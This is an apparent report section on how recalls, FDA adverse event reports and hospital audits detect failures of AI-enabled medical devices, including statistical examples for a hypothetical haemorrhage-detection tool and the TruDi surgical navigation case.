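Raw recall rates differ threefold between devices with and without a study, but most of that difference disappears once other characteristics are taken into account. Ren and colleagues estimated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups of devices. For devices with no information on a study, the adjusted ratio was 1.39, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52. A ratio of 1 means no effect, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a threefold increase. For a typical radiology product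 that combines software with hardware and has no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, which is about a third higher. The intervals around both figures were wide.

Ren and colleagues still describe missing information as a risk factor because their rule for calling something an association is lenient. It requires only an 80% probability that the effect runs in a given direction, whereas a 95% interval that excludes 1 corresponds to a probability of at least 97.5%. If no characteristic had any real effect, a simple analysis using the 80% rule would still report an association for about 40% of them, half in each direction. Ren's statistical model reduces the number of false findings by pulling small effects towards zero, but it estimated the effects of more than 30 characteristics from only 43 devices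 with a recall. The paper lists missing information as raising the risk, but not the confirmed absence of a study, which is odd if weak evidence leads to recalls.

The main confounder is probably hardware. Products that combine software with hardware had an adjusted hazard ratio of 4.45, with an interval of 1.92 to 10.66, which excludes 1. A scanner can have mechanical faults, such as a jammed lock or a cracked part, that a program on a hospital server can't have. A manufacturer that adds an AI feature to an existing scanner may also see less need for a clinical study.

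Suppose a device's risk of recall depended only on whether it included hardware, at 12.1% with hardware and 2.1% without. Hardware would then explain the entire raw difference if 57% of the devices without a study included it, compared with 5% of those with a study. The real split is probably less extreme, but hardware could still account for much of the gap. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their odds ratio of 2.8 may also be too high.

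Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls, and the adjusted odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for their devices. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more complicated machines to more hospitals, which gives each fault more chances to appear. Neither Lee's analysis nor Ren's adjusted for how widely hospitals used each device.

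Two later sources do little to settle the matter. *PROACTIVE-AI*, a dashboard that predicts recalls, ranks the number of patients in clinical trials as its most important predictor. The dashboard uses Lee's dataset, so some agreement with Lee's results is to be expected, though the paper presents it as agreement between independent methods. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) covers 193 high-risk treatment devices, not specifically AI, that the FDA had approved through its most demanding route. Serious recalls affected 35.2% of them by July 2025, a median of 2.6 years after approval.

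That study, by Mooghali and colleagues, found no consistent link between premarket evidence and serious recalls, but it did find one for Class I recalls, the most dangerous kind. These affected 33.3% of devices whose main study followed a single group of patients without controls, compared with 6.3% of devices whose main study included a control group followed over the same period. Better studies may therefore prevent some recalls of treatment devices, but many serious faults went undiscovered even under the strictest route to market.

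The reasons for the recalls of AI-enabled devices also weaken a simple causal claim. Lin's table includes a scanner with a faulty locking mechanism and a system whose operator could bypass the smoke-detector interlock after it detected smoke. A study of diagnostic accuracy on stored images would have found neither fault. Lee and colleagues use their result to argue for prospective testing and for clearances that expire without confirmatory data, but the recall figures alone are weak evidence for either.

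### What the recalls reveal about models

Software causes a larger share of recalls in AI-enabled devices than in devices generally. Chen and colleagues attribute 75 of the 162 recalls they reviewed (46%) to software, including 68 (42%) to software design, compared with 9% for all 510(k) devices. Lin's figure is higher, at 75.2%, partly because manufacturers were still investigating 37 of the recalls Chen reviewed. Software accounts for 60% of the rest.

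But most of the software in these products is not the model. Other code stores the images, matches them to patients, draws them on the screen and sends the results. The reasons in Lin's table are mainly failures of this surrounding code or of physical parts:

| What went wrong | Examples from Lin's table |
|---|---|
| Images and records | Flipped images, another patient's scan opened during a comparison, lost data |
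| Calculations and settings | Wrong radiation dose, incorrect reference ranges |
| Hardware | Low battery life, cracked probe handle, faulty lock |
| Laboratory materials | Badly formulated probes that caused false positives, weak reagents that caused false negatives |
| Labelling | Missing precautions |
| Accuracy | Low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment |

The last row covers one device with one recall. A few other entries are ambiguous, such as "incorrect measurements", which could come from a model or from the code around it. The table also gives only one or a few examples for each device, so a product with 27 recalls may have had problems the table omits. Still, none of the listed problems resembles that of the haemorrhage detector at Emory, which missed small bleeds far more often than large ones.

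In Lee's categories, "diagnostic or measurement errors" account for 109 of the 182 recalls. A diagnostic error can result from a flipped image or a bad reagent as easily as from a poor model, so we cannot tell from this figure how many models failed.

The data from Ren and colleagues are too weak to support their conclusion that problems with how people used the devices most often triggered recalls. The researchers took the problem codes from adverse event reports and manufacturers' safety notices about the same devices, not from the recalls. Of the 31 devices with a reported use problem, 12 also had a recall, but those recalls may have concerned other problems. Chen and colleagues looked at the causes recorded for the recalls and found "use error" in only two of 162.

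The listed causes of recalls would not identify a failure under distribution shift. Chen's comparison of all 510(k) devices has 42 categories, including storage, packaging and incorrect expiry dates, but none for training data, a change in patients or poor performance in a subgroup. The closest is probably "software in the use environment", which accounts for 93 recalls among all 510(k) devices and none among the AI-enabled ones. If a mammography tool began to flag too many women after an upgrade to the X-ray machines, as Mia did in Scotland, the manufacturer would probably have to file the problem under software design. A researcher counting recalls by category could not then distinguish it from a software crash.

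### Recalls since 2025

Recent recalls that clearly resulted from a model's accuracy are hard to find. The nearest case is DermaSensor, the skin cancer device that the FDA authorised with little evidence on darker skin. RecallCheck's *FDA Recall #Z-0583-2026* records a Class II recall in October 2025 because the device might "not meet specifications", which could lead to incorrect results or delayed referrals. The stated reason does not mention skin tone. The fault is more likely to lie in the optical parts or their calibration than in the model, because the recall affected only nine of 343 units, and units with the same software version should all have the same model.

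A recall in December 2025 removed three Siemens applications for analysing brain CT scans from some of the company's scanners. RecallCheck's *FDA Recall #Z-1240-2026* gives the reason as a lack of 510(k) clearance rather than a failure in a subgroup.

AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-2767-2026* describes heart-imaging software that could overstate measurements by 0.8% to 34.4%, but only with three-dimensional ultrasound data from Philips machines that also contained information on blood flow. This record looks the most like a subgroup failure, though it may not involve AI. It shows that a manufacturer can describe a failure confined to one kind of input in a recall notice once it has identified the pattern, which requires someone to compare results across types of equipment or patient.

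Regulators can also respond to a performance problem without a recall. In 2022, the FDA sent health care providers a letter warning that stroke software might not cover every artery in the brain. That letter would not appear in a search of the recall database.

### Why a low recall rate is weak reassurance

A tool can perform badly in a subgroup for years without breaking any rule that would lead to a recall. If the hypothetical haemorrhage tool is ten points less sensitive in patients over 85, each of the six extra haemorrhages it misses in a year looks like an ordinary miss, because the manufacturer never claimed the tool would find every haemorrhage. Even if a radiologist reported all six, the manufacturer might reasonably reply that the product was working as specified, since its overall sensitivity would still be close to the advertised 90%.

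A manufacturer that finds a problem may be able to fix it in a routine update. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Many of those updates probably had nothing to do with accuracy, but these studies don't include any that fixed a weak model without a recall. Lee and colleagues list this exclusion as a limitation.

Recall rates also have the wrong denominator for judging safety. The denominator is the number of devices on the FDA's list, but the risk to patients depends on how often hospitals use each device. A device that no hospital has bought counts the same as one that has read a million scans correctly, because neither has been recalled.

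All four studies started from the FDA's list of authorised devices, so their recall rates exclude tools that did not go through FDA review, such as Epic's first sepsis model.

A high number of recalls can be a good sign, because a manufacturer that tests its released products carefully will find more faults, and a conscientious one will report them. A hospital choosing between two haemorrhage tools should therefore ask both manufacturers for recent results by scanner, age group and size of bleed, rather than assume that the tool with fewer recalls is more accurate.

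## What adverse event reports show

A manufacturer normally has to accept that its product is at fault before a recall, while an adverse event report needs only a suspicion of serious harm or a potentially dangerous malfunction. The reports could therefore reveal failures of clinical AI that never led to a recall, but very few do. The FDA receives over two million reports a year for all devices, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. The largest count for AI-enabled devices is about 1,400 reports in nearly five years, and only 115 of those are known to mention a problem with software, an algorithm or programming.

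### Who must report what

Hospitals have had to report since an act of Congress in 1990, according to the Federal Register (2014), but their duties are much narrower than a manufacturer's. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives the current rules:

| Who learns of the event | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Tells the FDA | Tells the FDA | Tells the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action |
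| Importer | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer | Tells the manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital or other facility | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer | Tells the manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |

Doctors' offices are exempt from mandatory reporting. A doctor in an ordinary practice who relied on a false all-clear from DermaSensor, the skin cancer device for primary care, would have no duty to report it. Clinicians can still report voluntarily.

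Since 2018, manufacturers of some products have been able to send the FDA quarterly summaries of malfunctions instead of individual reports. In the data from Ren and colleagues, 552 of 903 AI-enabled devices were eligible for summary reporting, so one entry in the database may cover several malfunctions.

### From the ward to the database

Suppose an 87-year-old woman falls at home and the hypothetical hospital scans her head. She has a small haemorrhage, but the tool gives the scan a low score, so it stays in the ordinary queue. A radiologist finds the bleed three hours later, after she has lost consciousness. Six things have to happen before the case becomes a usable public record.

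1. Someone notices that the tool missed the bleed. The radiologist can see the haemorrhage but has no particular reason to check whether the tool flagged it. If the radiologist misses it too, nobody may ever find out.
2. Someone connects the harm with the tool. A brain haemorrhage can make a patient worse however quickly a doctor reads the scan. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the protocol for a systematic review, lists failure to make this connection among the reasons for poor reporting of device problems.
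3. A clinician reports it inside the hospital. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* also mentions staff who don't know how to report and workplaces where reporting is not the custom. ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, put the lack of recognition and reporting of harm fifth among its concerns for 2026, in ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access*.
4. The hospital passes it on. If the woman dies and the hospital suspects the tool, it must tell the FDA and the manufacturer. If she survives with a serious injury, it only has to tell the manufacturer. If she recovers quickly, it may not have to tell anyone.
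5. The manufacturer decides that the event is reportable. It has to evaluate the complaint, but it may conclude that a tool with an advertised sensitivity of 90% was working normally when it missed one bleed.
6. The report arrives with enough detail for someone to find and interpret it.

Manufacturers of all kinds of devices often fall short at the last two points. Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, describes a study of reports from September 2019 to December 2022. More than a million of them, nearly 30%, were late or had missing or invalid dates. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a newer study that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. The researchers said the FDA had allowed some companies to send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed"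 information.

Nobody knows how likely a miss is to pass each of the six steps. If the chance were 50% at each, one miss in 64 would become a usable report, and the hypothetical tool's 50 misses a year would produce an average of less than one report a year. The real figure is probably lower, because many misses cause no lasting harm.

### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI-enabled devices, all cleared through 510(k), to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two types of product account for 594 of them: a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes from a patient's sample by mass spectrometry (319) and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor (275).

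According to the paper, fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure does not fit the paper's table, in which the four most reported product types have 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. By either figure, the reports are very concentrated. The category for triage software, which includes haemorrhage detectors like Aidoc's, has two reports.

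As with recalls, a long list of reports may only show that a manufacturer is diligent. Some of the glucose reports also describe users' mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. A short list doesn't show that a product is safe, either. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send an emergency alert to the people who should have received it.

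Manufacturers classed 857 of the reports (91%) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, and both reports describe the death as unrelated to the device. In one case, a man's wife told the company he had died, and the monitor was later found to have played no part. In the other, the user's husband said she had many health problems, and there was no evidence that the device was involved.

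Babic and colleagues also object to the classification of an injury report from HeartFlow, whose product assesses blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. A patient had a negative result in January 2019, later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow found that an analyst, not the software, had made a mistake. The company's classification seems defensible, though, because the reporting rules also cover user error and the patient did receive a wrong result. Still, the case shows that researchers cannot take an "injury" report as evidence against a model.

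The reports lack much of the information that might reveal a pattern. All 943 omit where the event happened, so nobody can use them to compare hospitals. The event date is missing from 32%, compared with 22% of reports on devices generally, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13%.

### How often the AI was at fault

For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices and judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI. Another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. The true share of reports involving the AI could therefore be as high as 60%, or well below 25% if many of the possible links were false.

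An earlier study cited by Babic and colleagues examined 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 and attributed only 25 to errors in an algorithm. Most of the rest involved mechanical problems. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 reports, with faults such as an arm that moved without a command. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, while hospitals and other facilities filed 11.

The same researchers found that 43 of the 266 events (16%) had harmed someone. In 23 of those, the harm was extra exposure to X-rays, usually because staff had to repeat a failed scan. Only 18 events involved problems with how people used a device, but 10 of them led to harm, compared with 33 of the 248 that involved faults in the device. In five of the 18, a home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm while its owner was having a heart attack. The monitor was designed to detect irregular rhythms, not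 heart attacks, but one owner put off going to hospital because of the result.

The researchers also searched for reports about products that detect blocked arteries in the brain and found none. That was six months before the FDA warned hospitals that doctors might be misusing this software. Kunst's later study found that two such products missed about 40% of blockages when all vessels were included, so the absence of reports did not mean that the tools were finding every blockage.

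A report may be hard to interpret even when the person filing it plainly blames the AI. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, found at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, but declined to explain each case fully. Outsiders cannot check either number from the database.

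### Why the totals differ

| Analysis | Reports from | Devices searched | Matching method | Reports found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study cited by Babic | 2015 to October 2021 | 508 | Approval number and name, then a check that the device used AI | 266 |
| Babic and colleagues | 2010 to 2023 | 823 | FDA's 510(k) files | 943 |
| Lin and colleagues | Up to November 2024 | 691 | Submission number | 489 |
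| Reuters | 2021 to October 2025 | 1,357 | Not stated | At least 1,401 |

The two studies searched the same database for overlapping years, but their findings mostly differ. The longer lists and later dates explain some of the difference, but the choice of which products count as AI explains more. The 2015–2021 study left out blood glucose meters because it found no sign of machine learning in their approval documents, while glucose monitors make up 29% of Babic's total. The mammography machine that dominates the older study has no counterpart in Babic's table, where only two types of product have more than 101 reports and neither takes mammograms.

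The number of reports found also depends on how they are matched to devices. Few reports include a device's approval number, so a search by number misses many of them. A search by name finds more but can include unrelated products. In the 2015–2021 study, the researchers excluded all results for five product names because they could not confirm that the devices used AI. Including those results could have raised the total from 266 to over 16,000.

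Lin and colleagues matched reports to devices by submission number and found 489 reports for 36 of their 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Devices cleared since 2021 were less likely to have a report than older ones (2.0% compared with 7.1%), probably more because they had been on sale for less time than because they were safer. For the same reasons, the rise from Babic's 943 reports to Reuters' 1,401 does not establish a trend.

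### The TruDi case

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in roughly the three years before the announcement, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 reports since.

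The reports from late 2021 to November 2025 describe injuries to at least 10 people. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave the surgeon wrong information about where an instrument was inside the patient's head. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Reports about TruDi rose roughly ninefold, from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in four years). The AI could have caused some or all of that increase, but nobody has published how many operations used TruDi before and after the change. If surgeons used it three times as often, and people became three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold even if the system were just as safe.

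Both are plausible. Hospitals cancelled much of their elective surgery in 2020, which would have reduced use in the earlier period, and a new feature and its marketing campaign may have increased sales later. Serious injuries, lawsuits and news coverage could each have prompted surgeons to report faults they would once have ignored. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

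An instrument shown in the wrong place could also result from a tracking fault unrelated to the AI, or from other changes in the same update. TruDi was already tracking instruments before 2021, and the AI that Acclarent described identifies anatomy and plans a path.

The same surgeon operated on the two patients who had strokes. Both patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit describes the product as "arguably safer" before the change and claims that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link with the AI. Reuters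 could not verify the lawsuits' claims, and both cases were still in progress when it published.

Integra is right about what the reports can prove, but the reports provide no evidence that the AI is safe either. A ninefold increase is a good reason to investigate. The company could start by counting problems per operation under each software version. If hospitals installed the update on different dates, the company could also check whether problems rose at each hospital after its update, as researchers did with the four X-ray machines in Scotland.

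### Why a subgroup failure leaves no trace

The TruDi reports describe dramatic events in an operating theatre. By contrast, if the haemorrhage tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% in patients over 85, the hypothetical hospital would miss six more haemorrhages a year, and any that were reported to the FDA would appear as separate, unremarkable cases.

If 100 such hospitals used the tool and one miss in 64 were reported, the FDA would receive about 78 reports a year before the fall and 88 after it. The total would commonly vary by about nine from year to year by chance, so the increase would be easy to overlook. If every report gave the patient's age, an analyst might notice that reports about patients over 85 had doubled, from about nine to 19. But those reports would also double if hospitals began scanning twice as many people of that age. Even these counts are high, given that Babic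 and colleagues found two reports for the whole category of triage software.

Calibration is even harder to judge from single cases. Babic and colleagues ask whether a device has malfunctioned if it gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease that the patient turns out not to have. It is impossible to tell from that case alone, because one in five such patients should be free of the disease even if the device is well calibrated. If the device gave 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 had the disease, it would clearly be miscalibrated, but no single patient's report would show this. Distribution shift is not a reportable event either, a point Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) repeat in *AEGIS*, their proposal for a monitoring system.

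Problems with tools that clinicians stop trusting can also go unreported. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical triage product that doctors find useless and ignore. The doctors would not consider this a malfunction, so the manufacturer might never hear about it.

### Recalled devices without reports

Reports do give some indication of which products have faults. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. Of the 77 devices with a report or a notice, 21 (27%) were recalled, compared with 22 of the 826 devices with neither (2.7%).

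The tenfold difference overstates how well the records could predict a recall. Safety notices announce corrective action, so a notice and a recall may both refer to the same fix. The study also recorded only whether a device had ever had a report, so the report could have come after the recall.

In the same figures, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no linked report or notice. Without the European notices, 29 of the 43 (67%) had none. Lin and colleagues matched devices differently and found no linked report for 26 of 40 recalled devices (65%). Some reports probably exist under a name or number that the researchers didn't search for. Manufacturers may also have found many of these faults in their own testing, before anyone was hurt. Either way, someone who watched only the public reports would have had no warning of most recalls.

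### Proposed repairs

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every quarter on significant updates to a model's training data and substantial changes in the conditions where customers use it. These reports could also include performance in different groups of patients, and checks that the device gives similar results for similar patients. This is the most useful of the proposals because it covers measurements as well as incidents. But Babic and colleagues accept that a manufacturer can only report changes it knows about. When a hospital upgrades its X-ray machines, the maker of its mammography AI may not find out until the recall rate has jumped. Manufacturers would also need outcome data from hospitals to measure performance, and many don't have it.

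Usage counts would be simpler to collect and would have helped with TruDi. With the number of operations or scans for each software version, researchers could calculate reports per use instead of guessing at sales. They would still not know what share of problems people report, so a rise in the rate could come from publicity. The counts would also not reveal a fault in one subgroup unless the manufacturer broke them down by traits such as age and scanner.

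Codes specific to AI would make relevant reports easier to find. The international coding system that Ren and colleagues used has one broad category for all software, including AI. A missed haemorrhage would probably go under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings". openFDA shows 156,996 uses of that code from April to August 2026, across all devices, and 15,295 uses of a code for problems with no suitable term. But reporters could use a new code correctly only if they knew that the model was at fault, which Handley and colleagues often could not determine even after reading the whole report.

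In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which FDA officials said would replace the MAUDE database by the end of May and publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's commentary, expects the new system to include device reports back to 1986 and to draw charts, which MAUDE cannot do. MAUDE appeared to be still in use that summer, since The Capitol Forum published its *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) in August. Faster publication will help people who search the reports, but it won't identify the hospital, give the number of patients or reveal misses that nobody reported.

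Two networks try to get more information directly from hospitals. The FDA runs MedSun, in which over 300 clinical facilities report device problems and work with the agency to understand them. ECRI has run a free, confidential reporting service since 1972, which now also covers AI errors, including near misses and errors by tools that are not medical devices. Its staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found and issue public warnings where needed. The ECRI service addresses several of the points at which the missed haemorrhage could go unrecorded, since a clinician can report a suspicion without first showing that the tool caused harm.

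Both networks still depend on someone noticing the error. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Of these, 31% said they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and selective to give a national rate. But 35% were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output, and people who are unsure have nothing to report. To find errors that staff miss, a hospital has to compare the tool's output with a reference standard, including for patients whose care drew no complaints.

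## Choosing what to measure and obtaining outcomes

Confirming what a scan shows takes a specialist's time, so a hospital also needs measurements that require less of that time and, ideally, give earlier warning. There is no agreed list of such measurements. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked manufacturers and hospitals which performance measures and data sources they use, and how they balance expert review with automated checks, but it did not propose answers.

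### Five things to track

| What to track | Examples for the haemorrhage tool | Cost | Delay | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Scans received, patients' ages, scanner model and software version | Low | Minutes to days | Broken connections, new equipment, different patients | Concept drift; whether a change affects accuracy |
| Outputs | Share of scans flagged, spread of scores, scans with no result | Low | Days to weeks | A threshold that no longer suits the scans | Most falls in sensitivity |
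| Accuracy | Sensitivity and positive predictive value against a reference standard | High | Weeks to years | Real loss of performance | Errors that the reference standard shares |
| Clinicians' responses | Time until someone opens a flagged scan, how often radiologists reject a flag | Moderate | Days to weeks | Ignored flags, excessive trust | Whether the clinician or the tool was right |
| Patient outcomes | Time to treatment, disability, death | High | Weeks to months | Benefit or harm to patients | The cause, since much else affects outcomes |

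*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that automatically records the input, output, time, model version and clinician's interaction each time a model runs. A log like this would have shown the upgrade to the Scottish X-ray machines on the day it happened, but it would also have shown many harmless changes.

The share of scans flagged revealed the Scottish problem because the mammography tool's recall rate roughly tripled. A loss of sensitivity is much harder to see this way. If the haemorrhage tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% in all patients, it would flag 625 scans a year instead of 675, but the total commonly varies by about 24 by chance. A rise in prevalence from 10% to 11.3% would hide the fall. If the fall affected only patients over 85, the tool would still flag 669 scans.

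Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest measuring clinicians' responses by tracking how often they override the tool, how long they spend checking it and how often they follow wrong advice. A low override rate could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody checks it. To tell these apart, the hospital has to know which outputs were wrong, and that again requires a reference standard.

Patient outcomes matter most, but they are a poor way to detect small increases in harm. Six extra missed haemorrhages a year might cause one additional death or none, and no hospital could distinguish that from chance. Outcome reviews should also count benefits. Reviewers who found harmful advice from a language model in Kenyan clinics also judged that an existing risk to the patient had been fully mitigated in 118 of the 1,469 visits.

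### Why the truth is hard to obtain

Accuracy is the only one of the five measures that directly shows whether the tool is right, but calculating it requires knowing the outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes these as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

A cancer that a mammography tool misses may not be discovered until the woman has symptoms or attends her next screening, which can be years later. Some outcomes are known only for selected patients, since doctors don't biopsy people whose scans look normal. Others are never discovered, as when the haemorrhage tool and the radiologist both miss a small bleed and the patient recovers at home.

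### Auditing the scans the tool did not flag

Measuring the positive predictive value takes little extra work, because the hypothetical hospital has only 675 flagged scans a year and a radiologist reads each one soon after the tool flags it. Sensitivity also depends on the 4,325 unflagged scans, which contain 50 haemorrhages.

Suppose a specialist rereads a random sample of 400 unflagged scans each year. The expected number of misses is 400 × 50 / 4,325, or about 4.6. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, there are 100 haemorrhages among 4,375 unflagged scans, and the audit should find about 9.1 on average. The counts likely in each case overlap a good deal. The audit would find nine or more misses about 4% of the time if the tool were unchanged, and fewer than nine 43% of the time if its sensitivity had fallen to 80%.

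The audit provides very little information about patients over 85. Their proportional share of the sample is 48 scans. Among these, the expected number of misses is 0.6 if the tool's sensitivity is 90% and 1.1 if it is 80%. Even if sensitivity fell to 80%, about a third of audits would find no misses in this group.

The hospital can get more information from the same 400 readings by oversampling the subgroup, for example by taking 200 scans from patients over 85 and 200 from everyone else. As with an enriched premarket test, it then has to weight the results, here by the number of scans that each audited scan represents. If sensitivity has fallen to 80% in the older patients only, a typical audit might look like this:

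| Patients | Unflagged scans | Scans audited | Misses found | Scans each one represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 85 | 525 | 200 | 5 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 85 and under | 3,806 | 200 | 2 | 19 | 38 |
| Total | 4,331 | 400 | 7 | | 51 |

Without the weights, the hospital would extrapolate from seven misses in 400 scans to 76 in the whole year, which is far too high. With the weights, it can estimate the misses in each age group and add the haemorrhages that the tool flagged, 48 in patients over 85 and 396 in the rest. Estimated sensitivity is 48 out of 61 (79%) in the older group and 396 out of 434 (91%) in the younger one. Oversampling makes the overall figure less precise, since one miss more or less among the younger patients now changes the yearly estimate by 19.

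The tool's own scores can also guide the sample. Of the 50 missed haemorrhages, 40 are among the 800 scans with middling scores. A simple random audit would use about 326 of its 400 readings on low-scoring scans, which contain only ten misses. Reading 300 scans with middling scores and 100 with low scores would find about 15 misses instead of 4.6. The hospital should still include some low-scoring scans, because a new kind of failure could appear there, in which the tool gives confident but wrong scores. This method only works if the tool reports its scores, and some tools report only a yes or no.

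The number of haemorrhages that occur limits how precisely a hospital can estimate the tool's sensitivity, however it samples its scans. If the hospital reread every unflagged scan from patients over 85 for a year and found that the tool had detected 48 of 60 haemorrhages, the 95% interval for sensitivity would still run from 68% to 88%. Narrowing the interval requires data from several years or several hospitals. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) used a random sample of urgent head CTs that 44 UK hospitals had sent to one remote reading company.

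### Verification bias

Many evaluations skip the random sample and use whatever outcomes are available. If the hypothetical hospital confirmed only the flagged scans, it would know of 450 haemorrhages, all of them flagged, and would calculate a sensitivity of 100%. This error, called verification bias, arises when a patient's chance of getting the reference test depends on the result of the test under study.

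*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example of 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal images, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among the people who had biopsies, the sensitivity of imaging is 50 out of 55, or 91%. But if the biopsied people are typical of their groups, there are about 67 cancers among people with abnormal images and 50 among people with normal ones. The corrected sensitivity is then 67 out of 117, or 57%.

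The correction assumes that only the test result affected who had a biopsy. This assumption rarely holds in ordinary care, because doctors also consider symptoms and family history. A random audit meets the assumption by design.

Even a valid correction can be unstable. In the same example, the corrected sensitivity would be 77% if two cancers were found among the 40 people with normal images, but 87% if one were found. The audit of 400 head CTs has a milder form of this problem. Each miss it finds represents about 11 misses, so finding five instead of four lowers estimated sensitivity from 91% to 89%. Hospitals should therefore publish the number of misses used to calculate any estimate.

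A subtler version occurs when everyone gets a reference test but some people get a better one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. This would happen if a neuroradiologist reviewed the flagged scans while the hospital accepted the ordinary report for the rest.

The problem is common in published work on breast screening. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, found that only seven linked women with negative screens to a cancer registry. The other six counted only cancers that screening had detected, so they could not record a cancer that everyone missed as an AI error.

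### Radiologists' reports as a reference

A radiologist writes a report on every head CT, whether or not the tool flags it. Comparing the tool with these reports avoids rereading the scans, and a language model can extract the diagnoses, as in the Emory study. Reports are good enough to reveal some large differences in performance. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* compared a Viz.ai tool with neuroradiologists' reports on 4,203 scans. The tool detected 94% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 44% of those in the brain's fluid-filled chambers.

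However, the radiologist's report is not independent of the tool if the radiologist has seen its output. Suppose sensitivity falls to 80%, so that the tool misses 100 of 500 haemorrhages, and radiologists who trust it overlook half of those 100. The reports then contain 450 haemorrhages, of which the tool flagged 400. Its apparent sensitivity is 89%, which hides almost all of the decline.

Radiologists also miss bleeds that AI detects. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* shows two examples, one in a patient who had fallen. An automatic comparison with the radiologists' reports would have counted these correct detections as false positives.

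*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested automated grading, also with a Viz.ai tool, on 29,766 scans from 14 hospitals. Nine language models were used to classify whether the conclusion of each scan's report described a haemorrhage. Radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mainly those where the language models' results differed from the tool's, and found 236 (14%) too vague or incomplete to classify. Such a report might say only "no change".

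Among the clear reports, the best language model correctly identified 85% of those with a haemorrhage and 72% of those without. These figures would be higher in an ordinary sample, because the researchers had concentrated on disputed cases. Some errors had an obvious cause, such as counting a scalp bruise as a bleed inside the skull. The Viz.ai tool's score also depended on which language model was used as the reference. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the tool scored 0.52 against GPT-4o and 0.57 against a majority vote of all nine models, on the same scans.

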